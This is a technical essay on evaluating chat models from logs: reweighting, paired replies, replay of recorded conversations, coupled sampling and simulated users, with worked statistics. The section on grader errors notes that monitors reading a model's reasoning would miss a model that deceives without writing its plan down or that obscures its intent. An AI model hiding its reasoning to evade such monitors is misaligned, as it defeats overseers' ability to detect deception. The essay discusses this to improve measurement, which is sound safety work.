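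The paper's main warning is that constant tool use lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations among students with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, while raising it by 0.5 among those with high literacy and low confidence. Such differences are plausible, but dividing seven students into four groups leaves at least one group with a single member, so the study can't separate the effect of a user's type from the effect of being a particular person. The coach also hadn't recorded the probabilities of its choices, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them with classifiers, and they acknowledge that the one for tools was only moderately well calibrated. The study shows that a team can run this kind of analysis on a real product's log, but it gives little evidence about when a health coach should use tools.

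The action can also be the product's instructions to the model. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025), a policy picks one of many prompts, a fixed language model writes a sentence from it, and the user responds. The log contains few uses of each prompt, so the method pools sentences with similar meanings, whichever prompt produced them. This avoids very large weights but adds a small bias.

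### Short lists of replies

In one of the first applications of off-policy evaluation to language models, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) instead limited the possible replies to a short list. A model offers a ranked list of replies, and people rank the same list by preference. The goal is to estimate how often the model's first choice is also the people's favorite.

Their test used 500 prompts from the public Nectar dataset, each with seven replies written by various language models. Microsoft's Phi-3 served as the logging policy and Meta's Llama 3 as the target, along with mixtures of the two. For each prompt, the researchers rescaled each model's probabilities to add up to 100% across the seven replies. This makes the weights manageable, but neither model would normally be limited to seven replies that other models wrote.

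Plain inverse-propensity weighting did worst at every list length. Much of its noise came from the order of the list, since seven replies can appear in 5,040 orders. The researchers assumed that people's favorite depends on which replies they see, not on the order, so they also tried weighting by the probability of the set of replies. When the list contains all seven, every policy produces the same set and every weight is 1. Weighting by set did best on lists of more than two replies.

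With lists of two, a model that predicted the preferences worked well because people were split almost evenly between the two best replies, so a constant guess of 50% was nearly right. In simulations where the prediction model was wrong, its estimates became less accurate than those from weighting, while the doubly robust estimates lost less accuracy. The study supports using coarser weights where the problem allows it, but doesn't show that weighting works on freely written replies.

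### Weights on embeddings of replies

An embedding gives a continuous version of the same idea. The analyst compares how likely each model was to write a reply with this embedding, rather than this exact text. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) shows that the new weight is the average of the original weights over all the actions (here, replies) that share an embedding. A classifier trained to tell the two models' replies apart can also estimate this weight. Overlap is much easier to achieve, since two models may never write the same paragraph but often write similar ones. The method assumes that the embedding captures everything about a reply that affects its rating. This assumption fails if the embedding places a correct proof next to a subtly wrong one.

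Xiang and colleagues built the most recent of these methods and tested it on language models. It requires a log of one model's replies with human labels and a set of new, unlabeled replies from the target model. A group of small language models judges both sets. Their average judgment of the target's replies gives a first estimate. The method then corrects this estimate using the judges' errors on the logged replies, weighting each logged reply by how close it is to the target's replies in embedding space. It sets the weights by optimal transport, which minimizes the total distance between the weighted logged replies and the target's replies.

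In the main test, the log held 1,600 human votes from Chatbot Arena on battles between Koala-13b and four other early open models. The task was to estimate how often GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo would beat those four. The true win rates were 75.5% for GPT-4 and 60.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Average error, in percentage points | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 41.4 | 27.2 |
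| Doubly robust | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Judges plus unweighted correction | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Judges plus transport weights | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 15.3 | 22.8 |

Importance weighting alone failed badly, even though the weights came from a classifier on embeddings rather than from token probabilities, which were unavailable. Most of the improvement came from having judges read the target model's actual replies. The transport weights then roughly halved the remaining error for GPT-4.

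The accuracy depended on choices an analyst would have to make without knowing the answer. Replacing the embedding with simple word counts reduced the error for GPT-4 from 4.9 points to 1.3. But when the judges voted by majority instead of through a trained combination, the same replacement raised the error from 2.9 points to 11.4, slightly above that of the doubly robust estimate. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target, the error was slightly lower than the doubly robust estimate's (10.3 points against 12.5), but the difference varied considerably between runs.

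The proof that the method works assumes that the target model's replies lie in regions of the embedding space where the log also has replies, and that the judges make similar errors on nearby replies. Both assumptions become less plausible as the gap in ability between the two models widens, because a weak model's log contains few examples of the mistakes a judge might make on a strong model's replies. The method also covers only single replies, and extending it to longer conversations remains future work.

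### Learned reward models

The analyst doesn't need weights if a model can predict ratings well enough. They train a reward model on the logged ratings, generate new replies with the target model, and average the predicted ratings of those replies. This assumes that the reward model remains accurate on replies from a policy it wasn't trained on.

That assumption failed badly in part of the Meta study by Li and colleagues. In the 113 comparisons described earlier, the raw scores of their return-visit classifier confidently predicted the wrong direction 31 times. All 31 errors were among the 35 comparisons between versions from different capability tiers, and none were among the 78 within a tier. The raw scores got one of the 35 cross-tier comparisons right.

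The full system avoided these errors mainly because it included a term for whether the new version's tier was above or below the old one's. Its designers had fitted that term to past A/B test results, and they would not have found the problem from the log alone.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests retraining the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to the logged comparisons that the new policy would be more likely to produce. The weights are again ratios of whole-reply probabilities, so the correction becomes noisy when the policy has changed a lot, which is also when the correction is needed.

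### When weighting is worthwhile

Reweighting is most useful for estimating user reactions, which can't be measured just by generating fresh replies. It works best when a product randomizes a small number of choices and records the probabilities. For example, a company that randomly varies the style of its replies with known probabilities can later estimate the ratings for any other mix of those styles without running another experiment.

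Weighting whole replies is realistic only for very similar policies or very short texts. With 500-token replies, the effective sample size stays above a tenth of the log only if the mean squared ratio per token is below about 1.0046. *Stale but Stable* reports a divergence on the order of 0.001 between a model in training and the copy of it that writes the replies. If that figure is per token, the mean squared ratio is about 1.002, and the effective sample size would be only a little over a third of the log, even though the two policies are nearly identical. Successive training checkpoints or a small change in sampling temperature may be close enough, but two companies' models won't be.

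When a model differs substantially from the one that produced the logged replies, it is better to score its own replies with a reward model or a set of judges and correct the scores with human ratings. The results at Meta suggest treating the resulting estimate as a forecast until live tests have confirmed similar forecasts for models that differ by as much.

Reweighting is rarely worthwhile for behavior visible in the text, such as flattery or refusal. Calculating the weights requires the target model's probability for every logged token, and an analyst with that much access can almost always generate new replies from the target and grade those instead.

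## Logging the reply the user did not see

Reweighting estimates how a whole policy would perform. An analyst may instead want to know which features of a reply users react to, for example whether warmth leads to better ratings or longer conversations. An ordinary log is poor evidence for this if the model writes warmly mainly to people who would have been pleased anyway. The correlations with conversation length in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* have the same weakness, because the regression behind them adjusted only for how far into the conversation each message came.

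Athey, Imbens and Ji, in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (July 2026), propose using the algorithm's randomness. A chat model samples its replies, so the same context could have produced a different one. If the log also holds an alternative reply and the relative probability of the two replies, the analyst can estimate a feature's effect without observing the user traits that confound the usual comparison. They call these records logged counterfactual exposures.

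### How the method works

1. The model draws two replies to the same context, independently.
2. The system tosses a coin and shows the user one of them.
3. A grader who knows neither which reply the user saw nor how they reacted labels both as warm or plain.
4. The analyst discards the pairs in which both labels are the same.
5. In the remaining pairs, the analyst compares the reactions of users who saw the warm reply with those of users who saw the plain one.

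Suppose 500 of 1,000 users are confiding and 500 are brisk, but the log doesn't record which are which. The model responds to the difference, writing warmly to confiding users 80% of the time and to brisk users 20%. Warmth raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 10 percentage points, from 70% to 80% among confiding users and from 40% to 50% among brisk ones.

| Pair of replies | Chats | Thumbs-up after a warm reply | Thumbs-up after a plain reply |
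|---|---|---|---|
| Both warm | 340 | 266 of 340 (78%) | none shown |
| Both plain | 340 | none shown | 142 of 340 (42%) |
| One of each | 320 | 104 of 160 (65%) | 88 of 160 (55%) |
| All chats | 1,000 | 370 of 500 (74%) | 230 of 500 (46%) |

The ordinary comparison, in the bottom row, gives 28 points, while the mixed pairs give the correct 10. In the mixed pairs, the coin toss is as likely to show a confiding user the plain reply as the warm one, so the users shown each reply are half confiding and half brisk.

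The analyst can generate the second reply after the chat if the log holds the full context and the same model is still available with the same settings. The model's own sampling already randomized which reply the user saw, so there is no need for a coin toss between the two.

The estimate mainly reflects contexts where the model's warmth varies. If the model writes warmly with probability q, a pair is mixed with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 32% when q is 0.8 but under 10% when q is 0.95. If the model is nearly always warm to lonely users, the estimate will reflect them least. The method also needs many ratings. Detecting the 10-point effect with 80% power takes about 745 rated mixed pairs, which requires about 2,300 rated chats when q is 0.8. If users rate one chat in twenty, collecting those ratings takes about 47,000 chats.

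### Why the tied pairs have to go

Discarding the tied pairs removes two thirds of the log but no comparisons between warm and plain replies for the same kind of user. Confiding users make up 94% of the both-warm row and brisk users 94% of the both-plain row, so the 36-point gap between those rows mostly reflects the difference between the two kinds of user.

Athey, Imbens and Ji work out what happens to an analyst who keeps the ties. Counting each one as a zero dilutes the effect in proportion to the share of mixed pairs, here to 10 × 0.32 = 3.2 points. A worse error is to treat each tied pair as though the user had seen the less warm of two different replies. That subtracts twice the share of ties times their average outcome:

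3.2 − 2 × 0.68 × 60 = −78.4 points.

Nobody would believe that figure, but if only 5% of pairs were tied, with the same 60% approval, the same mistake would give a plausible 3.5 points.

Grading errors also make some tied pairs look mixed and a few mixed pairs look reversed. If the grader mislabels 10% of replies at random, the estimate in the example falls from 10 points to about 6.7.

The unshown replies also let the analyst test for selection. Among users who saw a warm reply, 78% gave a thumbs-up if the unshown reply was also warm, and 65% if it was plain. These users never saw the other reply, so it can't have caused the 13-point gap, which must come from differences between the users or their contexts. This is a reason not to trust the ordinary comparison.

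The paper illustrates this with a simulated linear example about loan pitches that a language model writes. As the simulated system matches pitches more closely to people's tastes, the ordinary regression estimate gets further from the true value. Adjusting for observed traits fixes this only when the matching uses those traits, while the within-pair estimate stays correct throughout. The simulation builds in the random display that the method requires, so it confirms the algebra but can't show how often real systems satisfy that assumption.

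### When one reply was likelier than the other

A fair coin toss makes weights unnecessary. They matter when the system favors one reply. Suppose the product prepares one warm and one plain reply for everybody, then shows the warm one to 80% of confiding users and 20% of brisk ones. Every pair is now mixed, but the raw gap is 28 points again. Propensity weighting corrects this. With P as the probability that a user would see the kind of reply they did see, weights of 1/P give

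The weighted estimates are 65% for warm replies, (320 × 1.25 + 50 × 5) / 1,000, and 55% for plain ones, (70 × 5 + 160 × 1.25) / 1,000.

A system that records its own choice probabilities supplies P directly. When the choice comes from the model's sampling, the token log-probabilities give the relative probability of two texts, if the company releases them. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer reports that these Google models don't return log-probabilities either, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Reasoning models are also harder to handle because the probability of the visible reply is an average over all the hidden reasoning that could have led to it.

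The alternative is replay. The analyst gives the system the recorded context repeatedly, labels each result, and stops when the kind of reply the user saw has come up r times. If this takes T attempts, the weight is T/r. Its average is exactly 1/P, and its variance is

(1 − P) / (r × P²).

For a brisk user who saw a warm reply, P is 0.2. With r = 5, replay takes 25 attempts on average and gives a weight that averages 5, with a standard deviation of 2. If replay instead ran exactly 25 attempts and used the reciprocal of the share that match, the weight would average about 6.2, even excluding the rare cases with no match. When P is very small, replay would need an enormous number of attempts, so the paper excludes users whose probability is too close to 0 or 1. With r = 5 and a limit of 50 attempts, the cutoff would be about 10%.

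The paper appears to recommend the same weight when the unshown reply is a fresh draw from the model, which would overcorrect. A brisk user sees a warm reply with a plain one unshown with probability 0.2 × 0.8, and a plain reply with a warm one unshown with probability 0.8 × 0.2, so the two orders are already balanced. Applying the weights to the mixed pairs in the first example would change the result from +10 points to −12.5.

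Replay is valid only if the replayed system is the one that produced the log. Athey, Imbens and Ji suggest a calibration check. In contexts where 30% of replays are warm, about 30% of the replies users saw should be warm. A mismatch could mean that the model version, system prompt or temperature has changed. The check needs many replays per context. In the example, regressing the shown labels on the replay frequencies with five replays per context would give a slope of 0.74 instead of 1 even if nothing had changed, because five replays give a noisy estimate of a probability. With 50, the slope would be 0.97. The check also covers only the labeled feature, so it would miss a model that had become less accurate but no less warm.

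### Warmth and whatever comes with it

The 10 points are the effect of giving users the warmer of two replies written by this particular model. If its warmer replies are also longer, the estimate includes the effect of length. In the paper's linear example, the estimate is the feature's own effect plus the effect of every other feature that changes with it. Suppose warmer replies are 60 words longer and every 10 extra words add one point. Length then accounts for six of the 10 points. A company would gain all 10 by always picking the warmer of two current drafts, but only four by making its model's replies warmer without making them longer.

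*Text-Transport* (2023) calls the combined quantity the natural effect and defends it as the more meaningful one. Optimism, for instance, nearly always comes with positive emotion, so the effect of optimism alone is hard to interpret. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) tries to estimate the effect of the attribute alone, which requires a good approximation of everything else in the text. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) assumes that one can change the attribute without changing others that affect the outcome. Warmth would violate this assumption if it always came with reassurance.

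An analyst can partly separate the effect of warmth from that of length by keeping only pairs of replies that differ in warmth and match in length. If warmth and length always change together, there are no such pairs. The coin toss that decided which reply the user saw remains valid within the matched pairs, but matching accounts only for features that someone has labeled.

Writing the replies to a specification gives more control. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) did not generate its warm answers independently of the neutral ones, so that only style would differ. But deliberately changing one feature can also change others. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), making a chatbot warmer changed the readability of its answers but not their length, and the effect of warmth alone was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included readability. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent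 Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) varies a feature by steering the model's internal representations, and still needs a statistical correction for the rest of the text.

An effect of warmth estimated from A's replies may not hold for B's, because A's warm replies might be long and reassuring while B's are short and funny.

### Two models draft and the user sees one reply

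Athey, Imbens and Ji propose, but don't test, a version for comparing two language models. Both models draft a reply, and the user sees and rates only one, chosen at random. This avoids the contrast effects of side-by-side votes.

The random display by itself is an A/B test. The unshown draft helps explain the result, as in these invented figures:

| Drafts | Share of chats | A's approval | B's approval | A minus B |
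|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, B plain | 30% | 66% | 58% | +8 points |
| Equally warm | 60% | 60% | 62% | −2 points |
| A plain, B warm | 10% | 54% | 66% | −12 points |
| All chats | 100% | 61.2% | 61.2% | 0 points |

An A/B test would show no overall preference between models A and B. In the paired drafts, users prefer B when both drafts are equally warm, but A makes up the difference by being warmer more often. Pairs with equal warmth are useful here because we are comparing models, and the two drafts still come from different ones. An A/B test that logged only the shown replies couldn't separate these two effects, since A's warm replies and B's would come from different sets of contexts.

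The second draft can also improve precision when the models often write identical replies. If an update changes only 5% of replies, the analyst can ignore the other 95% and get the same precision from a twentieth of the chats. Recommender teams already collect this kind of data. Spotify's *counterfactual logging* describes recording what another algorithm would have recommended in the same context. Running both systems on everything is expensive, so *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* proposes checking only a sample for differences. In its simulations, a sample of at most 0.1% of observations brought the bias close to zero. Two different chat models almost never write identical text, so this method would add little precision to a comparison between them.

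The main drawback is having to generate two replies to every message. The user doesn't have to wait for both, since the system can choose at random which model's reply to show and generate the other afterwards. If the models use tools, the system must prevent the model writing the unshown reply from sending an email or changing a file. Comparing models from two companies also means sending users' messages to both companies.

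No published study appears to have applied the full method to chat data. The closest case is compar:IA, a French government site for blind votes between chatbots. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random between streaming a new answer and showing a stored one all at once. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that the same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. This experiment varied the delivery rather than a feature of the reply, but it shows that a two-draft test has to deliver both models' replies in the same way.

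The method is harder to extend to whole conversations. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine assigning a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll provokes it further, so the rudeness each experiences depends partly on who they are. Similarly, choosing one reply by coin toss identifies the effect of that reply, including whatever it leads to, but not the effect of a warm conversation. Tossing again at every turn would produce the same mixed histories that complicate switching models mid-conversation. The two-draft design therefore suits rating a single reply better than measuring an outcome such as a return visit the following week, which may depend on dozens of replies.

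## Giving two models the same recorded conversations

An analyst can use replay to compare two models without live users on behavior that a grader can find in the text, such as flattery or a false claim to have finished a task. Williams and colleagues used replay at OpenAI to forecast how often unreleased models would misbehave.

### The procedure

1. Sample user messages uniformly at random from a model's recent traffic.
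2. Cut each conversation off just after the sampled message. The part that remains is the prefix.
3. Restore the system prompt, tools and memory that the product would supply.
4. Have each model write the next reply.
5. Remove the models' names, shuffle the replies and give them all to one fixed grader, which labels only the new reply.

Sampling messages uniformly gives a rate per reply. A conversation with 30 user messages supplies, on average, 30 times as many prefixes as a conversation with one, so heavy users count for more. An analyst who wants a rate per person has to sample users first. The result covers only the traffic the analyst can use. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

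The old model has to generate new replies too. Reusing its logged replies would take less compute, but they came from the live product, where the tools or the system prompt may have been different. Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, because real tool calls can have side effects, so the analyst may have to simulate them.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X answering prefixes from model Y's deployment, and r(X → Y) for the resulting behavior rate. If every chat in the original flattery example consists of one message and one reply, the four possible rates are:

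| | Prefixes from A's traffic | Prefixes from B's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A replies | r(A → A) = 8.4% | r(A → B) = 3.6% |
| B replies | r(B → A) = 10.2% | r(B → B) = 4.8% |

The logs contain only r(A → A) and r(B → B), which differ in both model and traffic. Replaying the recorded conversations gives the other two values, and within each column only the model changes.

### Paired statistics

Replay gives every prefix a pair of labels, one for each model, and the analysis should use this pairing. Suppose an analyst replays 100,000 prefixes and looks for a rare kind of deception.

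| | B deceives | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A deceives | 40 | 60 |
| A doesn't | 20 | 99,880 |

A deceives on 100 prefixes and B on 60, so the difference is 40 per 100,000. The 40 prefixes on which both models deceive add nothing to that difference, and they add no noise to it either. When the behavior is rare, the standard error is very nearly the square root of the number of prefixes on which the models disagree:

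√(60 + 20) ≈ 8.9 per 100,000.

If the two models had answered separate samples of 100,000 prefixes, it would have been

√(100 + 60) ≈ 12.6 per 100,000.

Pairing therefore narrows the 95% confidence interval from about 15–65 to about 22–58. Separate samples would have to be twice as large to give an interval this narrow. The gain depends on the models deceiving on the same prefixes. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect both to deceive on only about 0.06 prefixes instead of 40, and pairing would make almost no difference.

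One reply per prefix is usually the best use of a fixed budget, because each new prefix reduces the noise from both the choice of prefixes and the models' random sampling. A second reply to an old prefix reduces only the sampling noise. Repeated replies are useful for estimating a model's rate in one particular context.

These standard errors assume that the prefixes are independent, which fails if the same users appear repeatedly. Suppose that the 60 prefixes on which only A deceives come from 20 users with three each, and the 20 on which only B deceives come from 20 other users. The analyst should add up the differences within each user before squaring them:

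√(20 × 3² + 20 × 1²) ≈ 14.1 per 100,000.

This is larger than the unpaired figure, and the interval widens to about 12–68. With less tidy data, the analyst can draw users at random with replacement, keep all of each user's prefixes, recompute the difference and repeat thousands of times. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, resample whole conversations instead of users, because they test several changes to each conversation. Williams and colleagues calculate their error bars as if every reply were independent. This probably matters little for ChatGPT, where a random sample will seldom include the same person twice, but the error bars could be badly wrong for a small product with a few heavy users.

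### Grader errors that differ between models

The grader's mistakes also affect the comparison. The measured rate is

true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose that A's true rate of deception is 100 per 100,000 replies and B's is 60. A grader that catches 80% of the deception by either model and raises 10 false alarms per 100,000 replies will report rates of about 90 for A and 58 for B. The gap shrinks from 40 to 32, but B still looks better. If the grader catches only half of A's deception and 90% of B's, with the same rate of false alarms, it will report about 60 for A and 64 for B, and B will look worse. Neither pairing nor a larger sample would fix this, and removing the models' names wouldn't help if A's deception is itself harder to spot.

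One reason to expect such differences is that OpenAI's graders for misaligned behavior read the model's private reasoning as well as its reply. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. A model that writes out its plan to deceive in its reasoning would get a higher measured rate of deception than one that deceives equally often without writing the plan down.

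To correct for this, people can label a sample of each model's replies and adjust each model's rate separately. Measuring false alarms takes little reading, since reviewers need only read the replies that the grader flagged. Missed failures take much more reading to find. If the grader misses 50 of A's failures per 100,000 replies, reviewers will find about one for every 2,000 unflagged replies they read. They can concentrate on replies that a second grader flagged, but they will still miss failures that neither grader flags.

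### Sharing the random draws

Giving both models the same prefix removes one source of noise, but the models' random sampling adds more. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) reduce this sampling noise by having the models share their random draws.

A common type of sampler chooses a token by drawing a random number for every token in the vocabulary, adding the logarithm of that token's probability, and picking the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. In coupled generation, both models use the same random numbers at each position, which in practice means running them with the same random seed. This doesn't change either model's distribution of replies.

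Suppose that the only possible replies are "yes" and "no", and that A writes "yes" 10% of the time and B 12%. With separate draws, the models disagree 0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 19.6% of the time, mostly by chance. With shared draws, B writes "yes" whenever A does, so they disagree only 2% of the time. The expected difference is 2 points either way, but the shared draws estimate it with far less noise. In general,

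variance with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance of the two scores,

where the covariance is the one under shared draws. Coupling therefore helps when the models tend to succeed and fail together on the same random numbers.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues coupled pairs of models by using the same random numbers to generate both models' replies. On multiple-choice questions in computer science, this reduced the samples needed to compare Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters by 40%, and by up to 75% for the most similar pairs. The savings were smaller elsewhere. Among pairs of Qwen models, coupling saved at least 10% of the samples for about 61% of pairs on school mathematics problems and about 32% on programming problems. It saved almost no samples for very different models, likely because once two replies diverge, the same random numbers are used to pick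 from different continuations.

The method also requires control of the sampler and, in its basic form, a token vocabulary shared by both models. It therefore best suits a company comparing close versions of its own model, such as a model before and after compression.

Coupling can change the result when models are compared by win rate. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common prompts, each with a preferred answer and a worse one. A model wins a comparison if it gives the preferred answer and its opponent doesn't.

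| | Preferred answer, prompt 1 | Preferred answer, prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, separate draws | Win rate, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Model 2 | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

Model 1 gives the preferred answer most often, but it ranks last with separate draws and first with shared draws. According to the paper, a model wins some comparisons under ordinary sampling because it happened to draw a good answer while the other model drew a bad one. More data doesn't remove these wins, so a model's apparent advantage may reflect the sampling.

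Much of the problem in this example comes from how the win rate treats ties. If each tie counted as half a win, both kinds of sampling would rank the models by their average grade, as they should. That fix works when answers can get only two grades, but it isn't guaranteed to work with more.

The paper also tested six Llama models on 500 questions from real users, with GPT-4o as the judge. Under separate draws, an 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed copy of it had indistinguishable average win rates (38.6% and 38.3%). Under shared draws, the original led by 36.7% to 35.6%. The expected difference in behavior rates is the same under shared or separate draws, so an analyst comparing those rates doesn't have to choose between two answers.

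### The next reply and the rest of the conversation

The main conceptual limit of replay is that the old model wrote the earlier replies. Replay measures the direct effect of changing the model, which is the change in the next reply when everything before it stays the same. An A/B test measures the total effect, which also includes how the new model's earlier replies change the conversation. Williams and colleagues therefore call their method a single-turn approximation.

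Suppose that a company randomly assigns users to A or B, then replays each group's conversations up to the fifth user message through both models. These are invented rates of flattery in the fifth reply:

| | Conversations with A | Conversations with B |
|---|---|---|
| A writes the fifth reply | 10% | 16% |
| B writes the fifth reply | 12% | 20% |

The total effect of using B instead of A is 20 − 10 = 10 points. It splits into two parts:

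r(B → B) − r(A → A) = [r(B → A) − r(A → A)] + [r(B → B) − r(B → A)] = 2 + 8.

On the conversations with A, the direct effect is 2 points. The other 8 points come from the conversations that B's earlier replies led to, in which users confided more and B built on its own earlier praise. As with the image prompts in the DALL-E experiment, the split depends on which set is held fixed, and the direct effect is 4 points when measured on the conversations with B. A company that has only A's logs can measure A's own 10% and the 2-point direct effect, but nothing else in this table.

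OpenAI's data give a rough idea of how large the second part can be. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own. For each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, the rates on the two sets of prefixes differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Some of that difference will reflect changes in users and topics between the two periods, since nobody assigned the users at random. A factor of 2.5 may be tolerable in a forecast of how common a behavior will be, but it is larger than the factor of 1.7 that separated the two models in the deception example. Successive models from one company also probably shape conversations more similarly than models from different companies do.

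The outcome of an individual conversation can depend heavily on which model wrote the earlier turns. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 490 scenarios in which a user's requirements accumulate over several messages. In one, a beginner's spreadsheet grows into a large software project, and the model should finally object to the timeline. The researchers took cases where one model had passed and another had failed, and swapped their conversations up to the last message. Models that had failed passed 62.5% of the time when given the passing model's conversation, and models that had passed failed 60.4% of the time when given the failing model's. When a model received its own earlier conversation, the verdict never changed.

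These were stress tests, and the researchers selected cases where the models disagreed, so the typical effect on ordinary traffic is probably much smaller. Averages also changed less than individual verdicts. On 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 32.5% with a fixed history and 36.5% when a simulated user responded to the model.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that a history written by GPT-5.5 could help other models remember easily overlooked constraints, because GPT-5.5 had restated them. That benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the substance of GPT-5.5's replies and kept the user's messages. A weaker model's history could provide little benefit or introduce errors, so replaying its logs could understate how well a stronger model would do in its own conversations.

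Li and colleagues tested the influence of earlier replies more directly. They took conversations in which a user revealed a task piece by piece, replaced all the model's replies before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100, but it rose by 22 points on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 13 on coding. On tasks with a pass or fail result, about half of the earlier failures became successes, and 15% of the successes became failures. Some of these results would have changed on a rerun even with the original replies in place. In a related test that replaced one reply at a time, only 43 of 60 selected edits had the same kind of effect on all three attempts, even with random sampling turned off. The user's messages stayed fixed, so these experiments also leave out how users would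 have adapted to the changed replies.

### Simulated users

A company can estimate the total effect before a launch by having each model continue the conversation with another language model playing the user. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found that it did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

There is good evidence that interaction with users can change how two models compare. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people 396 multiple-choice questions to answer with the help of GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher. The gap shrank to 9 points when people used the chatbot immediately, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Users sometimes left out information the model needed. They also sometimes noticed the model's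 mistakes, and Llama made more of these than GPT-4o.

A model's accuracy on each question when it answered alone correlated at only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. If the two had measured the same thing, the correlation would have been around 0.9. This is weaker evidence against replay than against ordinary benchmarks, because replay uses messages that people wrote, including the vague ones. Also, the outcome measured was the person's final answer, which depends on more than the model's text. Training a simulator on some of these conversations raised the correlation between its results and the real ones by 22 to 26 points on new questions.

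*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators that lacked such training. The simulators were excessively cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration, which raised the success rates of the AI agents being tested. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulator could change an agent's success rate by up to 9 points on customer-service tasks. An error that affected both models equally would cancel out of a comparison, so it matters more whether simulated users react to a difference between models as people would.

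*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated users in WildChat conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, a difference of about 12 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases, so it showed no such difference. Luna often answered a challenge by restating its request, and counting the restatements that amounted to insistence as pushback would narrow the 12-point shortfall to between 5 and 8 points. Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes even corrected the belief it was supposed to hold.

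Suppose A challenges users more often than B. Real users would push back more against A, and the analyst could see whether A then gave in. If Luna played the user, much of that difference in pushback would disappear. Three other simulators, GPT-6.1 Sol and two Claude models, responded to challenges more like real users did, although all three pushed back far too often overall.

A deeper problem is that the simulated people may change depending on which model they are talking to. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls this user drift. A simulator usually starts from a short description, such as "a 30-year-old man", and infers everything else from the conversation. If one health coach talks about exercise in technical terms and another talks more generally, the simulator may play a serious athlete with the first and someone less active with the second. Both simulated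 users began with the same description, but the coaches are now being compared on different kinds of people, which is the confounding that matched traffic was supposed to remove.

A real person might confide more in a warmer model, and that difference is part of the model's total effect. But a model can't change a person's race or citizenship, so Lin and colleagues used such traits as negative controls. They had simulated users discuss a book or film with an assistant biased for or against it, then asked the users about traits that the conversation shouldn't affect. For most of the simulators tested, the answers differed between the two conditions, so the two groups no longer represented the same population.

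Adding more details to the starting description often reduced the drift. Questions closely related to the topic helped most, while general details such as income and education sometimes made it worse. For GPT-OSS-20B, the added details did little to reduce drift in the conversations about books and films. The estimated effects changed as the researchers added the first few details, then stabilized, which suggests that drift had distorted the original estimates. Starting the simulation from a long recorded prefix would probably also limit drift, since the prefix reveals much more about the user than an age and a sex. Neither study tested this.

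An analyst can check a simulator in both ways before relying on it. They can compare the simulated users' reactions to the behavior in question with those of real users in recorded conversations, and ask the simulated users about fixed traits to test whether the two models are still talking to the same kinds of people. If the simulator fails either check, estimating the total effect requires a randomized test with real users.

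## How well replayed rates predict deployed behavior

Replay could mispredict how often a new model will misbehave after launch if the new model attracts different conversations, if the replayed model lacks tools that the live one has, or if it recognizes a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for several OpenAI models with live traffic to find out how much these problems matter.

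### The data and the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. Besides the exclusions described earlier, the researchers excluded conversations from OpenAI employees, enterprise customers, the API and the coding agent Codex. They studied only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply. The results therefore describe consumer chat with reasoning models.

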